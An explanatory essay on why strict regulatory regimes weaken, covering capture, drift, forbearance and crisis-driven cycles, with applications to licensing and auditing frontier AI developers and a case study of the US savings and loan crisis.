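# How strict oversight regimes weaken, and what this means for licensing and auditing frontier AI developers

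## What it means for an oversight regime to last

Governments put strict rules on activities that can harm many people at once, such as taking deposits, building airliners, running nuclear reactors and selling medicines. An oversight regime consists of those rules and the civil servants or private examiners who apply them. Strict regimes do not always stay strict. Legislatures have repealed some, regulators have stopped enforcing others, and some have remained law while the industries they cover changed. This history is relevant to artificial intelligence because researchers, lawmakers and some companies have proposed licences or compulsory audits for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

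An oversight regime lasts if its effective strictness, meaning how much it changes what firms do, holds up. Effective strictness can decline while the law's written requirements stay the same, so the age of a statute is weak evidence of whether the regime has lasted.

### Licences and audits

A licensing regime forbids an activity until a public authority permits it. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, describes licensing as a "go or don't go" process that comes before the activity begins, whereas inspection and enforcement typically come later. For example, the *New drugs* section of the U.S. Code bars anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval of its application is in effect. The application must contain full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and effective.

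An audit regime lets a firm act without asking permission, while outside examiners check its conduct or its claims and report what they find. A listed company, for example, does business all year, and an accounting firm then examines its books and gives an opinion on its published accounts. The opinion has an effect only if someone acts on it, for instance if investors sell their shares or a regulator fines the company.

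A frontier AI developer could need a licence at more than one point. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. A developer would get and keep the deployment licence by showing that it met safety standards. The development licence could require security against theft of the model, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run (the long and expensive computation that produces a model). They argued for licensing development because thieves can take a model before its release, and because developers use models internally well before the public sees them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) puts the licensing points at training, at the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which let anyone with enough hardware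 run it), and at access through an API (the connection by which other companies' software uses the model).

Such a regime can be introduced in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a process in which developers first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit a structured case that a run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do, and eventually wait for a regulator's approval.

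Auditing would require developers to give access more than to seek permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, using non-public information. Developers would have to give auditors access to model internals, training processes, records of computing power allocation and governance, and staff for interviews. The paper grades audits on four levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the top level, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company, though Brundage and colleagues judged the upper two levels not yet feasible in January 2026. Two laws that both require "an audit" could therefore differ greatly in strictness, and audits can become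 less thorough while the law still requires "an audit". Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and they want rules that stop developers from seeking out lenient auditors.

Real proposals mix licensing and auditing. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private draft from the AI developer Anthropic under which registered outside evaluators would regularly review developers, and the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a sufficiently grave and near-term risk. The draft would thus add a narrow power of prohibition to an audit regime. The distinction still matters for durability, because a licence weakens when permission becomes easier to get or fewer activities need it, while an audit weakens when examiners see less, depend more on the firm, or have their reports ignored.

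### Three pressures

Regulatory relief is any change that lightens a duty, such as an exemption, a higher threshold, a delay or a waiver. Industry demands for relief are the most familiar pressure on a strict regime. A firm's request is weak evidence of whether relief is justified, because the firm has an interest in escaping the rule but may also know better than anyone where the rule is pointless. Regulatory capture is narrower and occurs when an industry, by its own action, steers regulation towards its interest and away from the public's. Anderljung and colleagues link the danger of capture to the regulator's expertise, since a regulator who knows much less than the firms is easier to capture and less able to enforce rules.

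An economic shock, such as a recession, a jump in interest rates or a sudden loss of funding, can make a rule unaffordable for many firms at once. A bank regulator can close one failing bank under the ordinary rules, but if several hundred are failing, the same rules would require it to close a good part of the industry. The regulator is then strongly tempted to wait for better times, even if no bank has lobbied for a delay.

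Loss of confidence means that regulators or lawmakers themselves doubt that their rules work or are worth the cost. It can come from good research, a change of political philosophy, or a long period without incidents in which the original danger starts to look remote. Confidence can fade quickly. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, and by 2026 a federal government worried about overregulation was opposing states' attempts to regulate them.

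These pressures are hard to separate in any real case. A downturn, for example, gives firms a better argument for relief, and officials who already doubt the rule are more receptive to it.

### The ways a regime weakens

Pressure has to act through something. The main routes are these:

- Repeal: the legislature strikes the rule out, which is the most visible route.
- Higher thresholds and exemptions: the rule stays but covers fewer firms or activities, as when a duty on models above a certain training size comes to apply only above ten times that size.
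- Delay: lawmakers or regulators push back the date on which a duty begins, sometimes more than once.
- Reinterpretation: officials or courts read the text differently and more loosely, without amending it.
- Delegation: the regulator hands its checks to private parties, who may include the regulated firm's own staff.
- Forbearance: the regulator chooses not to apply a rule that a firm has broken or cannot meet.
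- Cuts in staff or budget: fewer people look, and they look less closely.
- Technical change: the industry moves on while the text stays put, so the rule reaches less of what matters.

Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, distinguish displacement, where new rules replace old ones; layering, where lawmakers add new rules to old ones; drift, where the rules stay the same but their effects change because circumstances have changed; and conversion, where people use unchanged rules for new purposes. Repeal is close to displacement, exemptions are a form of layering, and reinterpretation is conversion, but forbearance and delegation do not fit these categories as well.

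Drift can weaken an oversight regime without anyone taking action. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, give the examples of a minimum wage that lawmakers never adjusted for inflation and an agency whose inspectors fail to keep pace with the activity they oversee. An agency that keeps fifty inspectors while the industry doubles in size has halved its coverage. In AI, the most obvious place for drift is the computing threshold. American bills often define the models they cover by the amount of computation used in training, but, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, better data and new algorithms can also produce a state-of-the-art model, so a developer might one day build a dangerous system below the threshold. Drift can also expand a regime. Galvin and Hacker studied programmes that grew through drift as well as ones that shrank, and a fixed computing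 threshold would cover more developers, including quite harmless ones, as computing became cheaper.

CSIS recounts that lawmakers removed compulsory third-party evaluation from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before either became law. The same pressures may have contributed, but the list excludes this case because the requirement never took effect and so could not weaken.

### Why text and effect come apart

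The economics of law enforcement offers a simple explanation of how an unchanged law can come to deter less. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated public spending on enforcement as one factor in the probability of catching an offender. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, treated deterrence, as a first approximation, as the probability of punishment times its size, so a 1 in 10 chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a certain loss of $100.

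Suppose a firm would have to spend $3m to comply with a safety rule. The fine for a violation is $10m and inspectors catch 40% of violators, so the expected penalty is 0.4 × $10m = $4m. Complying is cheaper, so the firm complies. The legislature then halves the number of inspectors but leaves the rule and the fine unchanged. Detection falls to 20% and the expected penalty drops to $2m, which is less than the $3m cost of complying, so the firm stops complying.

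In general the firm complies when

detection probability × fine > cost of compliance,

which puts the tipping point here at $3m ÷ $10m, or 30%. A cut that took detection from 40% to 35% would change nothing in this firm's behaviour, and a further cut of the same size past 30% would change everything. Across an industry the decline looks smoother because costs differ. Suppose five firms face compliance costs of $1m, $1.5m, $2.5m, $3m and $3.5m. All five comply when the expected penalty is $4m, and only two do when it is $2m.

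The arithmetic is simplified. It assumes that half the inspectors find half the violations, that firms care only about money, and that the fine is the only harm a firm suffers from being caught. It also ignores timing. If the $3m is a one-off expense and the firm expects two independent rounds of inspection, the chance that inspectors catch it at least once is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, and the expected penalty rises to $3.6m, so the firm would comply after all.

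A legislature could also restore deterrence by raising the fine above $15m without changing the number of inspectors. Stigler saw that this remedy has a limit, because if small offences carry the same heavy penalty as large ones, an offender has no reason to stop at a small one.

Staff cuts have a less predictable effect on a licensing regime. If a licensing office loses half its reviewers, it can examine each application less thoroughly, which loosens the regime, or take twice as long, which makes the regime harsher for applicants and gives them a good argument for relief.

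People who apply a rule can also make it stricter than its text. Mahoney and Thelen cite the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress created in 1964 in a deliberately weak form. Officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and courts read the law broadly, which produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

Effective strictness therefore needs to be measured, but the figures agencies publish are often poor measures of it. Stigler cited the Federal Trade Commission's report that in fiscal 1966 it inspected 12,625 plants for truthful labelling of furs and textiles and settled 213 cases, roughly one for every 59 plants. That ratio could mean that nearly everyone obeyed the law or that the inspectors missed most violations.

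### Telling harmful weakening from justified correction

When lawmakers have made a rule too strict, loosening it corrects a mistake. Stigler took the goal of enforcement to be as much compliance as society believes it can afford, rather than complete compliance. The OECD's *Best practice principles for licensing and permitting* says that licensing too often becomes the default response to uncertainty, even for low-risk activities, and that the layers of procedure slow innovation and raise costs. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour government enforcement for frontier AI, would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities and warn that poorly targeted rules could burden AI safety research.

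A workable test is whether later evidence supports the reason officials gave for the relief. If regulators exempted small firms on the grounds that they posed little risk, the relevant evidence is the record of harm among those firms. If regulators postponed a duty because companies needed time to prepare, the relevant evidence is whether companies were ready on the new date or asked for another postponement. The stated reason may not be the real motive, but it is on the public record, and motives usually are not. A decision can also be sensible given what officials knew and still turn out badly, so a failed test shows that the weakening did harm but does not show that anyone acted in bad faith.

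The hypothetical industry of five firms shows where the test can mislead. While inspectors would catch 40% of violators, all five firms comply and the inspectors find nothing. A legislator could conclude in good faith that the inspections waste money. After the cut, three firms stop complying, which shows that the reason for it was wrong, because the inspections had kept those firms compliant. But the smaller inspectorate catches only 20% of violators, or an average of 0.6 of the three firms per round. In many rounds it will catch nobody, and the cut will seem justified.

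When disasters are rare, it is harder to tell whether relief from a strict rule was safe. Suppose the rule holds the chance of a catastrophe to 1% a year and relief doubles it to 2%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% under the strict rule and about 82% under the loose one, so a decade without one is only slight evidence that the relief was safe. To judge better, regulators need to examine near misses, inspection findings from before and after the change, and comparisons with firms that never received the relief.

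## Theories of why strict rules weaken, and tests of them

Scholars disagree about who weakens strict rules. Some blame the regulated industry, which presses for looser ones. Others think that officials often loosen rules for their own reasons, some of them good, and would do so even if no firm lobbied them. If officials do much of the weakening without industry pressure, limits on lobbying will not keep a regime strict.

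### Concentrated gains and diffuse losses

The theory that industry causes strict rules to weaken owes most to the economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) described the state's power to coerce as a resource that industries try to use, and claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He thought any industry with enough political power would try to control the entry of rivals. This would benefit the industry more than a cash subsidy, which would attract new firms to share the money.

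Stigler argued that democracies often fail to refuse industries' requests because following the issue takes voters more effort than it is worth to them. He estimated that the quota on oil imports cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, while the industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Spread over some 205 million people, $5 billion is about $25 each, and few people would study energy policy to save $25. Nor could they vote on the quota separately, since they elect representatives who take positions on many subjects. A politician who turned down ten large industries would face ten well-funded efforts to replace him, and could not count on voters to notice the savings.

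The same arithmetic applies to an existing safety rule. Suppose repeal would save ten firms $20 million a year each and add $5 a year to the expected losses of each of 100 million people. The public would lose $500 million a year, which is more than the $200 million the firms would gain. But each firm has a reason to spend millions seeking repeal, while no citizen has a financial reason to spend more than $5 a year opposing it.

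Strict rules do not necessarily weaken, because they can suit established firms. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. On his account, this very strict regime lasted because it suited the existing airlines. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's less absolute view, in which even rules that do protect the public can favour large incumbents. Big drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far better than small innovators can, and the cost of complying with the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US banking law, led many smaller banks to exit. Established firms may therefore defend a costly licence and seek relief mainly from the duties that hurt them more than their rivals.

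Stigler's own tests were modest. He found that in the early 1930s American states set looser weight limits on trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railways ran long hauls and so faced less competition from trucks. These factors explained about half of the variation in limits between states for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel ones. He also tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier. More than half of the coefficients were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust". A sympathetic essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article, which seems fair on this evidence.

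Stigler said little about timing, but the political scientist Marver Bernstein had already described a life cycle for regulatory agencies in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), a critical study of American regulatory commissions. A long public campaign creates the agency. The young agency is combative but inexperienced, and the firms it regulates are better prepared. Once public attention moves on, the mature agency learns to get along with the industry and behaves more like a manager than a policeman. In old age it is passive and mostly tries to preserve the status quo.

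Weingast (1978) compared the life cycle with a model in which elections drive the agency. In that model, producers come to dominate policy when an issue stops winning votes, much as Bernstein expected. But a captured agency can revive if the issue starts to win votes again. If the model is right, an agency's age explains little by itself.

### Does lobbying buy leniency?

It is hard to show that lobbying changes regulation, because firms that lobby differ from firms that do not. *A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2012) matched American lenders' lobbying disclosures to their mortgage lending from 2000 to 2007. Lenders that lobbied more intensively on mortgage issues made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. Their lending grew faster, and so did the share of loans they packaged and sold to investors. In 2008, delinquency rates were higher in the areas where these lenders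 had expanded fastest. These lenders' stocks did unusually badly around the rescue of Bear Stearns and the collapse of Lehman Brothers, and unusually well when the government announced its bailout.

The study links lobbying to risk, not to any particular act of leniency. Lenders that already planned to take risks may have lobbied to protect that business, in which case lobbying would be a sign of their risk-taking, not a cause of it.

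Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start an enforcement action against American commercial and savings banks that lobbied. If ten in every hundred comparable banks would otherwise face an action, only five or six would if they lobbied. Lambert also found that lobbying banks were riskier than their peers and performed worse, which counts against innocent explanations, such as that they are better run or give regulators useful information.

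A bank's own circumstances might have driven both its lobbying and its treatment, so he used instrumental variables, a technique that relies on an outside factor that affects enforcement only through its effect on lobbying. Nobody can fully verify that condition. The 44.7% figure is good evidence that the effect is sizeable, but its exact size is less certain.

### Influence that falls short of capture

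Even a result like Lambert's might not count as capture under the strictest definition, which comes from a volume edited by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) quotes this definition, which covers only cases where the industry intentionally steers policy away from the public interest, and does so consistently or repeatedly. To prove capture on these terms, a researcher needs an account of the public interest that does not depend on hindsight, evidence that policy departed from it more than once, and evidence that the industry brought this about.

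James Kwak, a law professor, applied the standard to American bank regulators before 2008 and found it hard to meet, because regulators could plausibly argue at the time that freer markets would make credit cheaper. In one of his examples, a Californian sued Citibank over late fees. While the case was in the courts, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which freed Citibank from California's law, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. Kwak says one could still argue that sparing banks fifty sets of state rules would lower the cost of credit. Other decisions are harder to defend, such as when the Office of Thrift Supervision let the lender IndyMac backdate an injection of capital to look healthier than it was.

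Kwak's own theory is that officials can sincerely come to share the industry's outlook. People trust members of their own group, defer to people of higher status even when the status is irrelevant, and adopt the views of people they know socially. Experimenters can produce such effects with very slight cues. In one bargaining experiment, people labelled "stars", supposedly for their performance on a trivia quiz, received better offers than the others.

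In finance, 148 former employees of the regulatory agencies registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010, so officials often met people much like themselves. Kwak tells of a bank executive in 2010 who introduced himself to a visitor he thought was on the new consumer protection bureau's team. "No, I'm one of you," said the visitor, who worked for the bank's usual regulator.

Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that culture decided the outcome, because beliefs that spread this way usually have a respectable argument behind them too. He still thinks it would be a mistake to ignore its possible influence. An agency that guards only against bribes and job offers remains exposed to cultural influence.

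A natural experiment in bank supervision gives some idea of how much examiners' outlook matters. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) studies American banks where federal and state examiners take turns on a schedule fixed by law. Each bank faces both sets of examiners under identical rules and cannot choose between them. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. While federal examiners were in charge, banks reported lower asset quality and held more capital. Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid.

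The study found no evidence that state examiners went easy on banks in the hope of jobs there. State and federal examiners rated banks differently because they gave different weight to local economic conditions and, to some extent, because their resources differed. Concern for the local economy may be public-spirited, or it may be the kind of identification that Kwak describes. We cannot tell which from the ratings, or whether the federal examiner was right about any given bank. But strictness in practice can clearly vary a great deal under the same rules, without anything that looks like a bribe.

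### Avoidance

Firms can also weaken a rule without persuading anyone, by arranging their business so that the rule no longer applies to it. The economist Edward Kane called the resulting contest the regulatory dialectic, after Hegel. The rule is the thesis, firms' avoidance and lobbying are the antithesis, and re-regulation is the synthesis. *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (Kane 2011) describes how the synthesis becomes the new thesis, which firms then try to avoid or lobby against.

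Strict rules can weaken when firms adapt faster than regulators. Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, assumed that bank managers adapt more efficiently than the agencies that oversee them. As technology and markets change faster and the future becomes harder to predict, firms respond sooner and regulators respond later, and innovation can overwhelm the rules.

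If firms take three years to find a way round each new rule and the regulator takes one year to close the gap, the rule works for three years in every four. If faster change cuts the firms' search to one year and stretches the regulator's response to three, the rule works for only one year in four. The result resembles drift, except that firms cause it deliberately.

After 2010, American banks moved trades in swaps, a type of derivative contract, to foreign subsidiaries and arranged for the parent bank not to guarantee them. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission considered such trades outside its jurisdiction. Wall (2015), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, argues that when regulators remove risk from one set of institutions, it turns up elsewhere in the financial system. A regulator who watches only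 the original institutions may therefore wrongly conclude that total risk has fallen.

### Why regulators spare firms that fail together

A regulator can usually sell a failed bank to a healthy competitor, but when many banks fail at once, there are not enough healthy buyers. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models this situation and finds that the regulator's best remaining choice is to rescue some or all of the failed banks.

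A regulator would do best to commit in advance to closing failed banks, but will not want to keep that commitment once many have failed. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent. Acharya and Yorulmazer show that bankers who anticipate this have an incentive to make the same bets as each other, so that if they fail, they fail together.

Suppose two banks each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and a regulator rescues them only if both fail. If they lend to unrelated industries, both fail in 1% of years, and a bank that fails has a 10% chance of rescue. If they lend to the same industry and always fail together, both fail in 10% of years, and a bank that fails is certain to be rescued. Copying each other makes the owners better off and leaves each bank's own risk of failure unchanged, but it makes joint failure ten times as likely.

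*Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, suggested two ways to reduce the incentive. The regulator can let surviving banks buy failed ones at a discount, which makes it more profitable not to follow the crowd. It can also take part-ownership of the banks it rescues, so their owners gain less.

*Too Many to Fail?* (Brown and Dinç, 2011) looked for this forbearance in 21 emerging economies during the 1990s. Governments were less likely to close or take over a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak, even after controlling for the state of the economy, financial crises and the bank's size. The effect was stronger when the government was running a large budget deficit, which suggests that some governments waited because they could not afford to act.

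The effect was also stronger for larger banks. Acharya and Yorulmazer had expected small banks to have a stronger motive to herd, since large ones can often count on a rescue anyway. The result doesn't contradict their prediction, because banks herd before governments decide whether to show forbearance. Brown and Dinç's evidence comes from emerging economies in a single decade, though American regulators treated insolvent savings institutions similarly in the 1980s. The evidence shows that governments held back, but not whether they were wrong to, since closing a large part of a banking system in a recession also does damage.

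### Crashes, calm and confidence

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, builds on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small, cohesive groups out-organise large, scattered ones such as investors or the general public. After a crash, public anger makes it worthwhile for some politician to take on the work of organising the scattered group, and a reform passes. As the anger fades, the industry recovers its advantage. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* describes how the reform then weakens through equivocal implementation, tepid enforcement and finally erosion by the legislature. Coffee calls this rise and fall the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Rules against systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure brings down others, are especially likely to weaken, because even those who usually defend investors may prefer easier lending.

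The curve has no fixed period. Coffee says the American securities and banking laws that followed the 1929 crash stood largely untouched for half a century, whereas the retreat from Dodd-Frank began within a few years, and Congress eased parts of it in 2018. He attributes the difference to the villains of 1929, who were more vivid and better matched the reforms that were needed. In Europe he saw slower reform but, as of 2018, no comparable retreat, which he attributed to the European Union's fragmented politics, where no single election can change the direction of policy. These explanations are reasonable, but he found them after the event, and a theory that allows for cycles of five years or fifty is hard to disprove.

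*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund, compares ten famous financial booms and busts, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the crises of 2008 and after in the United States and Europe. During the booms, governments generally relaxed rules or supervision and often subsidised credit. After the busts, voters nearly always changed the government, and the new one tightened regulation. Dagher calls such policy procyclical, meaning it expands credit in good times and restricts it in bad ones. Sweden's banking crisis of the 1990s fitted the pattern least, and he wonders whether stronger institutions explain why.

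The oldest case, and one of the clearest, is Parliament's ban on new joint-stock companies that lacked official approval, which followed the South Sea crash. The ban lasted about a century, until Parliament repealed it in 1825 under intense lobbying at the height of the next great bubble. Coffee notes that the South Sea Company had supported the ban to get rid of competitors, which fits Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit.

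Dagher chose his ten episodes because they ended in spectacular crashes. His sample leaves out booms in which governments loosened the rules and no crisis followed, so it cannot show how often loosening leads to one. He also takes no position on how strict financial rules should be. Even so, governments seem to both loosen and tighten the rules at the wrong times. *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles* (2013) points out that tightening after a crash restricts credit when the economy needs more, and argues for rules that tighten in booms and loosen in downturns.

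Politicians' own incentives may be part of the cause. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) presents a model in which voters are polarised and cannot easily tell competent politicians from incompetent ones. Competent politicians then take risks with regulation to prove their ability, which makes policy procyclical and inefficient, even given what people knew beforehand.

A simpler explanation is that people want less regulation after a long calm. The economist Joshua Aizenman (2009) described a paradox in which the better a regulator performs, the less the public wants its services. People can see what regulation costs but can't identify who would have suffered in a crisis that did not happen. A long quiet period therefore leads to complacency and weaker regulation, and eventually to a calamity.

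A small calculation shows how this could happen to careful people. Suppose officials believe that the yearly chance of a crisis is constant but unknown, and represent their uncertainty with a Beta(1,19) distribution. The mean of a Beta(a,b) distribution is a/(a+b), so their initial estimate is 1/20, or 5%. Each crisis year adds one to a, and each quiet year adds one to b. After 25 quiet years, their distribution is Beta(1,44) and their estimate is 1/45, or about 2.2%.

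Suppose that a crisis would cost $1,000 billion, and that a rule costing $30 billion a year prevents crises altogether. If the annual chance of a crisis is 5%, the rule saves an expected $50 billion a year, well above its cost. At 2.2% it appears to save only $22 billion. The officials' estimate falls below the break-even point of 3% after 14 quiet years, and from then on they would favour repeal. If a crisis then arrived in year 26, their estimate would rise to 2/46, or 4.3%, and they would want the rule back. Support for the rule would thus fall and recover as in Coffee's curve, even without lobbying.

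They mistakenly treat calm under the rule as evidence about the risk without it. If the rule prevents every crisis, the years under it would have been quiet whatever the underlying risk, so the estimate of that risk should have stayed at 5%. If the rule only halves the risk, 25 quiet years are some evidence that the underlying risk is lower, and the estimate should fall to about 3.1%. The right conclusion therefore depends on how much the rule reduced the risk, which is usually what people disagree about.

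How far the estimate falls also depends on how firm the original belief was. Officials who began with a Beta(5,95) belief, which has the same 5% average but five times as much evidence behind it, would lower their estimate only to 4%, even if they made the same mistake. Confidence should therefore fade fastest in rules that were based on little evidence.

Lobbying and honest misjudgement both lead to strict rules after a crash and looser ones in the calm that follows, so a record of historical cycles like Dagher's cannot be used to distinguish them. Comparisons between firms at the same time, such as Lambert's, are more useful because a general loss of confidence in the rules would not by itself favour the banks that lobby.

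### Do laws passed in a crisis deserve to last?

Unlike much of this literature, Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, does not treat erosion as a loss. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano 2014) revisits her "iron law" that lawmakers pass major financial legislation in a crisis, when they know least about what caused it, and then find their mistakes hard to undo. She would give such laws a sunset clause, under which they expire on a set date unless renewed, so that lawmakers have to review them once they know more. In *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, she traces that law's costly implementation to its political origins.

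The history of Dodd-Frank gives her some support. The Act runs to 848 pages and, by one law firm's count, requires agencies to write 390 rules. Wall notes that the president signed it in July 2010, six months before Congress's commission on the causes of the crisis published its report. Wall thinks the haste was understandable because reformers knew that public interest would fade and their opponents would recover. They therefore took a wide range of measures, hoping the useful ones were among them.

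Coffee accepts that rushed laws can go too far. He says that the internal-control audits that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 were too costly for smaller companies, and that Dodd-Frank's original $50 billion threshold for close supervision was probably too low, though the $250 billion threshold that replaced it may be too high. But he argues that such flaws usually disappear quickly in the later half of the cycle. If he is right about the cycle, a sunset clause is risky, because the renewal vote would come when the public had stopped paying attention and the industry was strong again.

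A sunset clause would also require a rule's supporters, rather than its opponents, to get a bill through Congress. Wall points out that opponents of an American bill have many places to stop it, and that most bills never reach a floor vote in either chamber. These obstacles, which otherwise protect an existing rule from repeal, would then help the industry block its renewal. Romano and Coffee may both be right about Congress, since outright repeal is rare, as Romano would expect, while agencies can soften a law for years without a vote in Congress.

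In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examined which American reforms survived after enactment. The reforms that lasted had broken up the coalition that benefited from the old arrangement and had given firms and other groups reasons to invest in the new one. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, carriers rebuilt their routes and business plans around competition, and a return to the old system soon became impractical. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special tax breaks but left in place the politics that had produced them, and Congress resumed granting new ones.

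Wall describes a similar process in finance, where some firms can comply with existing rules more cheaply than potential competitors could and so have a reason to block change. Such firms can help a strict rule last. But the firms most willing to defend a rule may be the ones it shelters from competition, so a rule can last for decades without doing the public much good.

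## The US savings and loan crisis, 1979–1991

In the early 1980s a jump in interest rates made several hundred American savings institutions insolvent, and the government relaxed the rules under which it should have closed them. Acharya and Yorulmazer later modelled this problem, in which so many firms are failing at once that enforcing the ordinary rules would do more harm than regulators are willing to accept.

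Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits from households and lent the money as home mortgages. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board regulated them and ran their deposit insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation. In 1980 the insurer covered about 4,000 thrifts with $604 billion in assets. Commercial banks had different regulators and a separate insurer, the FDIC, which later wrote a critical history of the crisis, *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*.

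### How higher rates made thrifts insolvent

A typical mortgage paid the thrift a fixed rate for decades, while depositors could withdraw their money at short notice. This worked as long as rates stayed low. When market rates rose sharply after 1979, federal ceilings on deposit rates prevented thrifts from matching them, and savers moved their deposits to money market funds. Congress decided in 1980 to phase out the ceilings. Thrifts could then compete for deposits, but they had to pay far more for them.

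Suppose a thrift has $100m of mortgages that earn 6%, $100m of deposits, and $5m of capital (the amount by which its assets exceed its debts). It keeps the $5m in cash and office buildings. If it has to pay depositors 11%, it takes in $6m a year and pays out $11m. The $5m loss uses up all its capital in one year, even if every borrower pays on time.

The accounts understate the damage. If the mortgages pay only interest for ten years and then return the principal, a buyer who wants an 11% return would pay about $71m for them. At market prices, the thrift therefore owes $24m more than its assets are worth on the day rates rise, although its books still show $5m of capital.

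The thrift industry as a whole earned $781 million in 1980, then lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Its tangible capital, which leaves out accounting items such as goodwill, fell from 5.3% of assets to 0.5%. At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent by this measure.

To close the insolvent savings and loans, the insurer would have had to cover their depositors' losses. A national commission estimated in 1993 that this would have cost about $25 billion in early 1983, around four times the insurer's reserves. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and did not want to alarm the public with mass closures. Many officials also believed that the insolvencies existed only on paper and would disappear once interest rates fell.

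### Relief, step by step

The law had required thrifts to hold capital equal to 5% of insured deposits. In 1980 Congress replaced this with a range of 3% to 6% and let the Bank Board choose the level. The Board cut the requirement to 4% in November 1980 and to 3% in January 1982.

Two older rules lowered the actual requirement further. New thrifts had 20 years to build up to the full amount, and the Board based the requirement on a five-year average of deposits. A thrift that had $20m of deposits for four years and then grew to $100m had an average of $36m, so it needed only about $1.1m of capital. A new thrift with $2m of capital could reach $1.3 billion in assets by the end of its first year.

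The Board also loosened its definition of capital. From September 1981, a thrift that sold mortgages at a loss because rates had risen could spread the loss over ten years and list the part not yet written off as an asset. The insurer could buy certificates from a troubled thrift, usually paying with promissory notes, and the thrift counted the certificates as capital. Congress wrote this kind of forbearance into law in the Garn–St Germain Act of 1982, which authorised a programme of "net worth certificates" to keep weak institutions open until they recovered.

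The most far-reaching accounting change came in July 1982, when the Board let thrifts write off goodwill over up to 40 years instead of ten. When a healthy thrift took over an insolvent one, it valued the acquired mortgages at market prices and recorded the shortfall as an asset called goodwill. In the FDIC's example, a $100,000 mortgage worth only $80,000 produces $20,000 of goodwill. The buyer could count the $20,000 discount on the mortgage as income over about ten years, or $2,000 a year. Under the old rule, writing off the goodwill over the same ten years cancelled out that income. Over 40 years, the write-off was only $500 a year, so the buyer could report $1,500 a year of profit for a decade just because it had bought an insolvent thrift.

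The Board liked this method because it attracted buyers without costing the insurer much cash. Goodwill on thrifts' books rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, when it made up two-thirds of the industry's capital under the Board's rules. The Board generally could not intervene until a thrift was insolvent under those same lenient rules, so counting goodwill as capital made it harder for the Board to act later.

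Meanwhile, Congress and the states expanded what thrifts could do. The laws of 1980 and 1982 let federal thrifts make consumer and commercial loans and lend developers the whole appraised value of a project. Congress also raised deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. California was worried that its thrifts were switching to federal charters, so from January 1983 it let state-chartered thrifts invest in real estate without limit. In April 1982 the Board dropped its rule that a federal thrift with shareholders must have at least 400 of them, so a single developer could own one.

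The case for the wider powers was respectable. Thrifts were in trouble because they held little except long fixed-rate mortgages, and diversification could reduce that risk. The FDIC's *Banking Legislation and Regulation* recounts that two official inquiries in the 1970s had recommended new lending powers. But Congress neglected the accompanying recommendations to strengthen supervision and reform deposit insurance.

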